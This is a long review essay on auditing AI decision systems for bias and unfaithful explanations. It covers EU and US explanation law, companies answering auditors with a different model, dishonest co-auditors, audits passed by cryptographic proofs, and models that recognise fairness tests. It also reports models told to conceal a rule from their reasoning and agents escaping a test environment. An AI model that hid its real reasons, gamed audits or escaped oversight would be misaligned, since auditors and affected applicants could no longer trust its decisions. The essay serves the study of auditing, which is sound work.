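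Popoola and Sheppard's formula doesn't support quite so strong a claim. It compares members of one group with other, similar people, and an auditor with enough records could estimate both sides. The auditor makes the causal assumptions earlier, when deciding which features are relevant and which, like a postcode, may stand in for race. The claim fits a stricter standard they also propose, under which a person's explanation shouldn't change when only that person's group changes.

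They add a proposition that, for any black-box explanation tool, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive identical explanations, because the tool can't distinguish two models that give the same outputs for every input it queries. The wording doesn't fit their definition of fairness, which is based on the explanations themselves, so identical explanations would make both models fair or both unfair. The proposition makes sense if "unfair" describes how the model actually decides, and then it is a good reason not to accept an explanation that shows no bias as proof of fairness.

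An auditor who can run interventions avoids the problem with records. A counterfactual pair shows how the same model treats one file under both labels, so the auditor can learn, without a theory of society, whether a sentence about religion changed the decision. With a language model, the auditor can also compare the two rationales, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for loan applications.

An auditor can only partly avoid the need for a causal model, because the causally consistent change that Kusner and colleagues described still requires one. Identical rationales also don't prove that the model decided both files in the same way. And the result applies to the model the auditor tested, which may differ from the one used for customers if the company adapts its answers to the audit.

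### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and a right to contest them. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to decide what it did require. The court answered much of that question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

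A mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including her score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false. It warned that the right of access would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information.

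The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

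The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. A bank that passes on a language model's plausible but false rationale would seem to fall short, although the case concerned a conventional credit score. The court's suggestion about changed data describes a counterfactual explanation, and since many of these may exist for one decision, the company can choose which to give. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a firmer check, in which the company would also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score. The customer could then compare the stated rule with its results, much as an outcome audit would.

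This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a company can't necessarily avoid it by passing a score to someone else for the final decision. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

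The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more of the decisions that people make with a model's help. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for hiring and credit scoring. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly harms someone's interests, that person can ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

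An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the duties for uses listed in Annex III moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products moved by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains these duties but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so applicants may be unable to use the right it grants before December 2027. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

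In the United States, lenders must send a refused applicant an adverse-action notice or tell the applicant how to obtain the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the specific principal reasons, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This again requires faithful explanations, so a lender can't comply just by asking a language model for a convincing explanation.

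None of these rules prescribes a test of whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but the *Digital Omnibus* makes one such test easier to run. Auditors often need to know people's ethnicity or religion to compare outcomes, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. Auditors can avoid the restriction by writing pairs of synthetic applications, because the applicants are fictional.

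## Audits of decisions when the audited company may adapt its answers

Bordt and colleagues advised examiners to ignore a company's explanations and test its decisions. Such testing works only if the auditor and the customers get their answers from the same system. A company that can identify the auditor's queries may answer them with a fairer model, and a language model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. Even when nobody is cheating, the audit's result can depend on whether the auditor asks for a rating or a ranking.

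### One model for customers, another for the auditor

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a platform that serves its customers with one model, $h_p$, and answers the auditor with another, $h_m$. The auditor sends a set of cases and calculates the gap between two groups' rates of favourable answers. The platform receives all the cases at once and knows they come from the auditor. It takes the answers $h_p$ would give and changes as few as it can to eliminate the gap.

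These assumptions favour the platform, since an auditor can also send cases one at a time through an ordinary account, but they are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators have to announce audits in advance. They also cite criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which had behaved differently before and during the research.

The auditor's defence is to know some of the right answers. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will get some of these cases wrong, and too many errors will give it away. The auditor accepts the answers as honest only if

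$$L(h_m, D_a) < \tau$$

where $D_a$ is the auditor's set of labelled cases, $L$ measures the error on them and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

In a constructed example, a lender's model approves 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 200 of 500 in group B. To hide the 20-point gap, the lender has to change 100 answers, refusing 50 more people in A and approving 50 more in B. Its real model gets 150 of the 1,000 cases wrong, and the auditor tolerates 200 errors. Changing a right answer adds an error and changing a wrong one removes an error, so if $c$ of the changes fall on wrong answers, the total becomes

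$$150 + (100 - c) - c = 250 - 2c$$

The lender escapes if $c$ is at least 25. If it knows the auditor's labels, it can start with its own mistakes. Otherwise it has to guess which cases those are, and borderline cases are a good guess because its model gets many of them wrong.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that no such check works once the platform knows it. Let $\mathcal{H}_a$ be the set of models the auditor would find plausible and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of fair models. The platform can answer with any model in both sets and will appear honest and fair. If no model were in both sets, the auditor could call the platform unfair without querying it. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is open to this manipulation because the platform can see the dataset too.

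For secret labels, they calculate the chance of detection geometrically. The answers to $n$ cases form a point in $n$-dimensional space. The plausible models fill a ball of radius $\tau$ around the correct answers, and the fair models form a flat surface at distance $\delta$ from its centre. The platform moves from its real model to the nearest point on that surface, and the auditor detects the move if it ends outside the ball. If the real model is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the probability of detection is

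$$P = \frac{\int_0^{r} (1-t^2)^{k}\, dt \; - \; r\,(1-r^2)^{k}}{\int_0^{1} (1-t^2)^{k}\, dt}, \qquad r = \frac{\delta}{\tau}, \quad k = \frac{n-1}{2}$$

The published theorem is written differently and has a sign error, which amounts to adding $r(1-r^2)^k$ here instead of subtracting it. The error contradicts the volumes in the proof and would give a probability of 1.16 for $n = 2$ and $\delta/\tau = 0.5$. The same error invalidates the lower bound that the paper derives from the theorem. With the corrected formula and $\delta/\tau = 0.1$, the auditor detects the manipulation 20 per cent of the time with 100 cases, 83 per cent with 500 and 98 per cent with 1,000.

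If $\delta$ is 0, the auditor never detects the manipulation. This happens when the correct answers are equally favourable to both groups, because moving towards equal rates then takes the platform no further from the truth. In this idealised geometry, the method cannot catch a lender that refuses people in one group who are just as creditworthy as those in the other, which is what most people mean by discrimination.

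The improvement with more cases also depends on the assumption about where the real model lies. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so the formula in effect assumes that the platform's model already makes almost as many errors as the auditor allows. A platform with a more accurate model could alter more of its answers without exceeding that limit.

The experiments are consistent with this less hopeful view. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used US census data from Minnesota to predict who was employed, and photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling. To simulate manipulation, they applied four standard methods for repairing unfair models, but only to the auditor's cases. The platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, almost all the unfairness of the original models. The researchers then increased the auditor's cases from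 100 to 5,000 and set the tolerance at the error rate of the best model they could train. The unfairness a platform could hide fell to zero only for smiling, where good models make few errors and the auditor can be strict. In the other three settings, the platform could still hide some unfairness. Lending is probably closer to these three, because repayment is hard to predict and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

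### Tests that look like tests

A language model's answers to an audit may change with the question format, even if the company does nothing. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help under names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than White ones and showed no clear difference between Black and White claimants.

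Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000. When the requests differed only in the name, most models nearly always gave equal shares, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, so that no prompt was an obvious test, the gap was $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise the obvious tests, but accepts that equal shares are also the right answer to identical requests. Part of the increase could be noise, because the measure averages absolute gaps and the amounts vary more when the situations differ.

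Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half of Lukk's figure, and the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points.

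The researchers then showed each model one of its own earlier requests and asked what the request had been for. One version of the question listed possible purposes, and the other let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models called the request a test of fairness or bias.

| | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
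| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |
| Single application | 50% | 0% |

The list evidently suggested the answer, since models chose "fairness test" for 74 per cent of rankings with no racial contrast. But even without the list, they usually identified the transparent comparisons. An auditor can reduce the risk that a model recognizes the test by submitting the two versions of a counterfactual pair separately, because no model described an application shown alone as a fairness test in its own words.

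A model may recognise a test when asked about it later, even if that recognition didn't change its answer. The models tied all four candidates in every transparent comparison of race, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so Vohra and Ravikiran can't tell whether the ties came from recognising the test or from the applications being equivalent. Either way, the ties don't show how a model would treat applicants whose files differ.

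The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The data are too noisy to establish that order matters more, but an auditor who always listed one group first could easily mistake the order effect for demographic bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake themselves. In their test of reworded instructions, the schedule paired Black names with weaker applications, which made those names appear to score 0.32 points lower. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording was about 0.01 points.

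Auditors who claim bias need to show that each group had the same applications in the same positions, and that an irrelevant change, such as a different hobby, doesn't produce a similar gap. If they report no bias, they need to state the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. With 12,000 more placements in hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black names as large as the 0.067 places that Lukk had found for Asian names, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

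Even the hiring result applies only to the prompts tested, which were short and left out the company details that produced gaps of up to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's study.

### Fewer queries and more auditors

Every new prompt or question format needs its own test, and queries cost money. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing informative ones. Their method trains two small language models to reproduce the answers collected so far, one while making the gap between groups as large as those answers allow and the other while making it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, and stops when their estimates of the gap are close.

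Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much more accurately a model ranks positive cases above negative ones for one group than for the other. To estimate this gap within 0.02, they needed 144 queries on average for a comment-moderation model they had deliberately biased, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from biographies, they needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. However, the true gap in that model was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate off by 0.02 could miss much of it.

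Hartmann and colleagues assume that the company answers honestly. If it gave the auditor false answers, the two small models would converge on the wrong gap. Sending queries in rounds at least makes manipulation harder, because the company can't see the whole audit before it answers.

Several organisations could also share the work. Hospitals and employers hold realistic files that they can't show to one another, but Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, point out that they only need to exchange counts. If all the auditors together send $n_A$ queries about group A and receive $y_A$ positive answers, and likewise for group B, the combined gap is

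$$\frac{y_A}{n_A} - \frac{y_B}{n_B}$$

An auditor who secretly works for the company can invent counts, and the other auditors can't check those counts without seeing the files. In tests with 20 honest auditors and Llama 3.1 8B, two dishonest auditors were enough to make all three unfair cases pass as fair in every run.

The proposed defence, published in October 2026, collects counts in rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. If the largest deviation is $S$ standard deviations, capped at 8, the new counts receive the weight

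$$w = \frac{1}{(1+S)^2}$$

Suppose a dishonest auditor first reports that half of the 150 answers for group A were positive, and then that all of them were. The second report is about 12 standard deviations from the first, so it gets only 1/81 of the weight it would otherwise have. Using the median across auditors would instead penalise honest auditors whose files are unusual.

Across runs with 1 to 19 dishonest auditors, the defence cut the share of unfair models declared fair from 97 to 3 per cent, and the average error in the estimated gap from 0.158 to 0.034. It did worst when the true gap was 6.3 points, just above the permitted 5, where 9 per cent of verdicts were wrong.

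The dishonest auditors in these tests were exposed because they kept changing their reports to cancel out the honest ones. An auditor who told the same lie in every round would keep nearly full weight. Biswas and colleagues reply that such an auditor gives up the ability to adapt, but this may matter little, since the company knows its own approval rates and could work out a suitable lie in advance. The defence also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the company can't tell audit queries from ordinary ones. A company that can tell them apart could manipulate the audit without a dishonest auditor's help.

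### How much access an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained auditing models for several tasks. They varied the number of queries, the computing power and the access to the audited model's internals to compare how much each helped.

Queries and computing power mattered most for measuring a fairness gap in small synthetic classifiers. Each reduced the average error by up to 0.10, while access to the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of a model's answers.

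In the second task, the auditing model had to detect a dishonest company that sometimes answered a query with its model's response to a different, similar case. From yes-or-no answers alone, the auditing model did no better than chance, however many queries it made, because a yes or no doesn't reveal which case produced it. Its average score rose from 0.50 (chance) to about 0.69 when it also had access to the company model's raw scores and all its internal layers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' auditor can do better from yes-or-no answers only because its secret labels supply information that the answers lack.

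Only the third task, detecting lies, used large language models. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the detectors scored 0.92, slightly higher than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. But with full access and all the data, the score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to an average of 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor with full access could still miss a form of deception they hadn't prepared for.

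Companies resist giving such access because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved.

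### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography can let an auditor check a model without seeing it. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them, so it can't later pass off another model as the one it committed to. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement about the hidden model, such as "it is 95 per cent accurate on these cases", and reveals nothing else. After the audit, the company can accompany each decision about a customer with a proof that the same model produced it. This would prevent the switch between $h_p$ and $h_m$.

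A valid proof would not ensure that the model treats new cases as it treated the auditor's. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines companies that see the audit cases before committing to a model. Such a company can build a model that behaves well on those cases and differently everywhere else. In one experiment, a model passed with over 99 per cent accuracy but scored below 30 per cent on new cases from the same population. The proof was valid because the model was that accurate on the audit cases.

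Requiring a proof of correct training doesn't solve the problem, since the company can train the model correctly on data it has doctored. Luck and colleagues also showed that such data can pass statistical tests that compare it with the audit cases. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the scheme was proposed for use with public datasets. They recommend that the company commit first and that the auditor then test the model on fresh, independent cases. The auditor can't safely reuse those cases once the company has learned a substantial part of them.

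*FairZK* (2025) calculates bounds on a model's unfairness without a test set, using the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs, and proves the result in zero knowledge. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, but even small language models have billions. The accuracy of the bounds also depends on how well the aggregate information describes the people the model will judge.

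The same tools can certify an explanation. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank commits to its model and then proves that it ran LIME correctly on that model. LIME relies on random samples, so the bank and the customer each contribute a random number to prevent the bank from picking samples that give a convenient answer. For networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

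This removes some of the freedom that worried Bordt and colleagues, such as using one model for decisions and another for explanations. But Yadav and colleagues accept that it doesn't stop a company from training a model to mislead LIME, so a customer could receive a valid proof of a misleading explanation.

For a language model, the commitment would also have to cover the prompt. A company that committed only to the parameters could pass the audit with a plain prompt and then add its own text for real applicants.

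## An automated search for influences that models do not mention

An outcome audit can only test factors that somebody has thought of. An auditor who swaps names and finds no gap in outcomes has not learnt whether spelling, hobbies or tone affect them. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use language models to propose the factors, write the counterfactual pairs and read the rationales. The search needs only black-box access to the model under test.

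### Two conditions

For each factor $c$, the search writes two versions of an application $x$: $x_c^{+}$, in which the factor is present or stronger, and $x_c^{-}$, in which it is absent or weaker. If $M(x) = 1$ means approval, the pairs whose decisions flip fall into two sets:

$$D^{+} = \{x : M(x_c^{+}) = 1,\; M(x_c^{-}) = 0\}, \qquad D^{-} = \{x : M(x_c^{+}) = 0,\; M(x_c^{-}) = 1\}$$

The factor is an unmentioned influence if one set is significantly larger than the other on McNemar's test, and if the model cites the factor in at most 30 per cent of the flipped pairs:

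$$\frac{1}{|D^{+} \cup D^{-}|} \sum_{x \,\in\, D^{+} \cup D^{-}} V(c, x) \;\le\; 0.3$$

Here $V(c, x)$ is 1 if either rationale in the pair uses the factor as a justification, and 0 otherwise. Repeating the applicant's own words doesn't count.

Oddly, the definition counts a dismissal as a mention. If a model writes that religion is not a factor and then bases its decision on religion, the search may drop that influence from its results. Arcuschin and colleagues elsewhere treat such cases as errors in their filter. An auditor would want them listed separately, because falsely denying an influence is worse than not mentioning it.

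### From thirty files to a list of influences

The search first groups similar applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 is given these 30 applications, without the tested model's decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased human evaluator. For each factor, o3 writes one instruction for adding it to an application, one for removing it, and a note on what would count as mentioning it.

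GPT-4.1-mini then writes the pairs. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per factor on a five-point scale for whether anything else changed that could affect the decision. A factor is kept if at least three-quarters of its pairs score 4 or 5. This check removed 235 of 556 factors and left 90 for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for university admissions.

Next, the tested model decides a sample of the original applications, and GPT-5-mini reads the rationales. The search drops any factor that more than 30 per cent of them cite. The remaining factors go through four to six rounds of testing, starting with about 200 pairs and adding more each time. In each round, the search drops factors that the model cites too often in flipped pairs and applies McNemar's test to the rest.

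With 152 factors and the usual 5 per cent threshold, seven or eight would look significant by chance alone. The search therefore divides the threshold by the number of factors (the Bonferroni correction), which gives $\alpha' = 0.05/152 \approx 0.00033$. Checking the same factor several times also creates extra chances of a false alarm, so the early rounds use a much stricter threshold, known as O'Brien–Fleming:

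$$\alpha_s = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right]$$

where $t_s$ is the share of the applications used so far, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is about 3.59 in this case. Halfway through, a factor needs a p-value below about 0.0000004 to stop early as a confirmed influence. At the end it needs only 0.00033. The search also gives up on a factor whose chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1 per cent. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for the whole study, or $97 for each influence reported.

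### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 hiring files built from Karvonen and Marks's résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They report 52 unmentioned influences with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some are near-duplicates, because swapping pronouns and swapping first names count as separate factors. The table gives the size of the effects in percentage points and how many models showed them.

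| Favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.8–5.1 (5 models) | 1.5–2.8 (5) | 2.6–6.0 (3) |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 2.7–5.1 (5) | 2.0–6.0 (2) | 2.6–5.8 (4) |
| Minority religions | – | 3.7 (1) | – |
| Spanish speakers | 4.0 (1) | – | – |
| Applicants with good English | – | 2.1–4.8 (3) | – |
| Formal writers | – | 3.3–4.4 (2) | – |

A factor marked with a dash may still have had an influence. Good English raised acceptance in a hiring test by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79 per cent of its rationales, so the search left it out. Living near the job added 20 points in another test, and the model always mentioned it.

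Every gender influence favoured women, and every racial influence favoured the minority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, though they have no direct evidence. Newer models may behave differently. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between Black and White names ran from −0.5 to 0.2 points, which rules out effects of 3 to 5 points for their prompts. But the prompts did not ask for a rationale, and the models mostly ran with reasoning switched off.

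### Religion in a loan application

Miguel Garcia, a fictional 44-year-old professor in Stockton, California, earns $77,460 and has a credit score of 774. He wants to borrow $3,918 for a holiday abroad, and his debts take up 53.6 per cent of his income. One version of his application also describes him as a practising Christian who attends his local church, and the other describes him as a practising Hindu who is active in his temple.

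Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the Christian applicant, saying that an excellent credit score doesn't offset the burden of his current debt and that borrowing for a holiday adds unnecessary risk. It approved the Hindu applicant, saying that the same score suggested he had handled heavy debts before and that the loan was small for his income. It didn't mention religion in either explanation, and a loan officer could defend either argument.

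The 3.7-point advantage for minority religions across the loan files is highly significant ($p = 9.15 \times 10^{-7}$), but the published 95 per cent interval is wide, at 0.4 to 7.0 points, because the formula treats the two versions as unrelated groups of applicants. The p-value corresponds to an effect about 4.9 standard errors from zero, so the standard error for the pairs is roughly 0.75 points and the interval becomes

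$$3.7 \pm 1.96 \times 0.75 \;\approx\; 2.2 \text{ to } 5.2$$

The same formula explains why 17 of the 52 published intervals include zero, although all 52 influences passed a stricter test.

A careful reader might miss the factor even at Claude's mention rate of 12.4 per cent, because only 5 to 20 per cent of pairs typically flipped in these experiments. A random sample of 100 rationales would include 5 to 20 from files where the factor made a difference, and at most two or three of those would mention it.

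Stating the applicant's ethnicity had a larger effect, 6.0 points, but Claude cited it in only 1.7 per cent of flipped cases. In one pair, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asked for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the file listed him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, citing an implausible income for a janitor and possible fraud. When the file listed him as African American, the model described the income as strong and approved the loan. An auditor who read only the refusal would probably have approved of the model's caution.

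Claude was the only model with religion among its reported influences, but the other six are not necessarily neutral. The search dropped religion for all of them because they mentioned it too often. It also reported no unmentioned influences for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, where the baseline filter had removed 69 of the 79 factors. In 67.5 per cent of its original rationales, Grok discussed whether the applicant seemed to belong to a minority. Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying bias still exists in Grok, but they didn't measure it, because the filter removes factors before the paired test. An auditor looking for any discrimination, whether or not the model mentions it, would have to run the paired test on the removed factors too.

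### How reliable are the findings?

Rewriting a file can change more than the intended factor. GPT-4.1-mini shortened a résumé by cutting achievements, so a preference for the longer version could have been reasonable. The quality check caught this case but let through the Spanish factor, even though some variants added experience translating technical documents as well as fluency. Names are also ambiguous because, as Vohra and Ravikiran note, they suggest social class as well as race.

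To find the cause of the preference for Spanish, Arcuschin and colleagues compared it with French, German and Mandarin on 200 pairs each. In the first round, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in four models, while French and German had little effect. The researchers see this as a sign that ethnicity plays a part. However, none of the effects survived the full procedure, and the four models didn't include QwQ-32B, the model in which the search had found the preference.

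A person checked 75 of the pairs that GPT-5.2 had rated, and the two scores were within one point of each other 80 per cent of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because one point separates a pass from a fail. Another check would be to make irrelevant edits of the same size. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) replaces random words near the tested feature in 20 different ways, measures the share of files in which the real edit flips the decision more often than the random ones do, and requires that share to be above 55 per cent. As defined, the share can't exceed the share of files that flip at all, so the threshold would reject every influence in the loan and hiring tests. The random edits would still be useful if the test also compared the direction of the flips, as McNemar's test does.

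The search also depends on a model's judgement of what counts as a mention. GPT-5-mini agreed with two human readers on 84 per cent of 100 rationales, and when they disagreed, the model was more often the one that saw a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought. For one type of hint, a combination of word patterns and model judges found an acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of chains, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9 per cent. Claude had to decide whether the hint served as a reason, whereas the other method often counted any appearance of it in the text. A judge that finds mentions too readily makes the search discard real unmentioned influences, so its list is more likely to be too short than too long.

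The 30 per cent threshold matters less for most factors. Among 1,185 combinations of factor and model with flipped pairs, only 8.2 per cent had a mention rate between 20 and 40 per cent. But a threshold of 10 per cent would have excluded religion (mentioned 12.4 per cent of the time) and Spanish (11.8 per cent), while keeping ethnicity (1.7 per cent) and formal writing (2.4 per cent). The totals in a separate table, described as the number of significant hiring influences left at different thresholds, actually count all the factors left after the baseline filter. The total for Gemma 3 12B, for example, is 82, but the search reported one influence for that model.

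Some influences are too small to find. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the smallest detectable effect is about

$$\left(z_{\alpha'/2} + 0.84\right)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs that flip and $n$ the number of pairs. For 1,600 pairs and a corrected threshold of 0.001, this is 4.6 points if a fifth of the pairs flip, and 2.3 points if a twentieth do. Results near the limit vary between runs. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender influence every time, but one for minority ethnicity only twice.

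The search cannot find a factor that nobody has proposed, however large the sample. The auditor can add her own candidates, and someone who has worked in lending will think of some that o3 does not generate.

A reported influence may also be lawful. An employer with Spanish-speaking customers could justify preferring Spanish speakers, although the job description in this test didn't ask for the language. Formal writing has no obvious bearing on whether someone repays a loan, but it isn't a protected characteristic like religion. Favoring it could still disadvantage a protected group whose members write less formally on average. The search doesn't test for this, so the auditor would need to compare outcomes between groups and ask whether the lender can justify the preference.

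### Reasoning models and natural influences

Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged planted hints much more often than other models. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether this also holds for influences that nobody planted, using two models built on the same base. QwQ-32B was trained to reason using reinforcement learning, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct received ordinary instruction training. On the loan task, each model had three influences that it did not mention. Both favoured minority applicants, but only QwQ favoured women and only Qwen2.5 favoured formal writing.

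They also report that QwQ mentioned 96 of its 99 significant influences and the other model mentioned 104 of its 107, or about 97 per cent for both. These figures are unreliable because the 99 are all the factors left after the baseline filter, and another table lists 25 of them as not significant. The procedure also drops any factor the model mentions before testing its significance, so some of the other 74 may have had no effect either. The comparison shows that a reasoning model can have natural influences it doesn't mention, but it is too weak to show that reasoning training makes no difference.

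Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a planted hint is an explicit signal that a model can recognise and report, while a natural preference is part of how it reads the file. This fits the lower rates that Gema and colleagues found when models had to infer a user's preference from raw material. When they asked 11 models about the preference directly, each identified it more than 80 per cent of the time, so the models could usually infer it.

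Natural preferences also appear in much simpler choices. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined models that were supposed to choose between activities at random. If a model picks its favourite with probability $p$, the estimated share of biased choices is $2(p - 0.5)$, so if it picks its favourite 75 per cent of the time, an estimated half of its choices are biased. The models rarely mentioned this bias and mostly described the choice as random, or as close to random as they could manage.

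Mention rates also vary among influences that researchers introduced deliberately, so whether an influence is natural can't fully explain the differences. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), models trained to have a known bias cited race in 79 per cent of their biased answers, gender in 44 per cent and age in 9 per cent. AI agents auditing the models with black-box access had the most success with race and the least with age. This matching order suggests that the agents relied heavily on the models' own statements, though the three biases came from different tasks, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

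### A cue in the prompt template

Suppose a bank adds a sentence to its prompt template that makes the model more lenient. The search would miss it, because o3 looks for factors in the part of the prompt that varies between applicants, and both versions of every pair contain the sentence.

In a constructed example with 1,000 applications, adding the sentence turns 120 refusals into approvals and 20 approvals into refusals. The search changes the applicants' religion and finds 30 flips in each direction, so it reports nothing. To detect the sentence's effect, the auditor has to run the same applications with and without it. McNemar's statistic is then $(120-20)^2/140 \approx 71$, far larger than expected by chance.

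A template can also affect one group more than another. If $k$ is the template with the suspect passage and $k_0$ the one without it, the auditor needs the difference between two gaps:

$$\left[P(M(k, x^{+})=1) - P(M(k, x^{-})=1)\right] - \left[P(M(k_0, x^{+})=1) - P(M(k_0, x^{-})=1)\right]$$

For Mistral's race gap with and without Meta's company text, this comes to $11.6 - 1.9 = 9.7$ points. A search using only the full prompt could have found the 11.6-point gap, but would not have traced it to the company text.

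Arcuschin and colleagues planted rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The rules told Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject applicants with a certain attribute and to keep this out of its reasoning. The search detected 34 of 40 such rules, and missed the other six because GPT-5-mini wrongly judged that the reasoning mentioned the attribute. When the model was told to state the rule openly, the search correctly excluded all 40. Although the rule was the same for every applicant, the search could detect it by varying the attribute. All 20 attributes came from the search's own list of candidates, which o3 had proposed, so the test doesn't show how well the search would detect a rule about an attribute not on that list.

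In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo judged political statements with and without an instruction to answer as a Republican and hide that it was doing so. The instruction raised the model's rate of agreement by 23.4 points, and its reasoning never mentioned the assumed identity. The same comparison would work on each passage of a bank's template, with a neutral passage of similar length as a control.

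The auditor needs the full prompt for this, and the bank may not have it. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) describe how a model's developer, the company that deploys it and others in between can each add instructions without seeing the rest. They gave six commercial models the same demographic information in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and moving it could also change how the models ranked people for resources. An auditor who pastes a bank's instructions into a user message is therefore not testing the bank's system.

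A broker's sentence that appears in only some applications presents a different difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1 per cent of résumés. If a cue is equally rare and the 30 files are a random sample, the chance that o3 sees even one example is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

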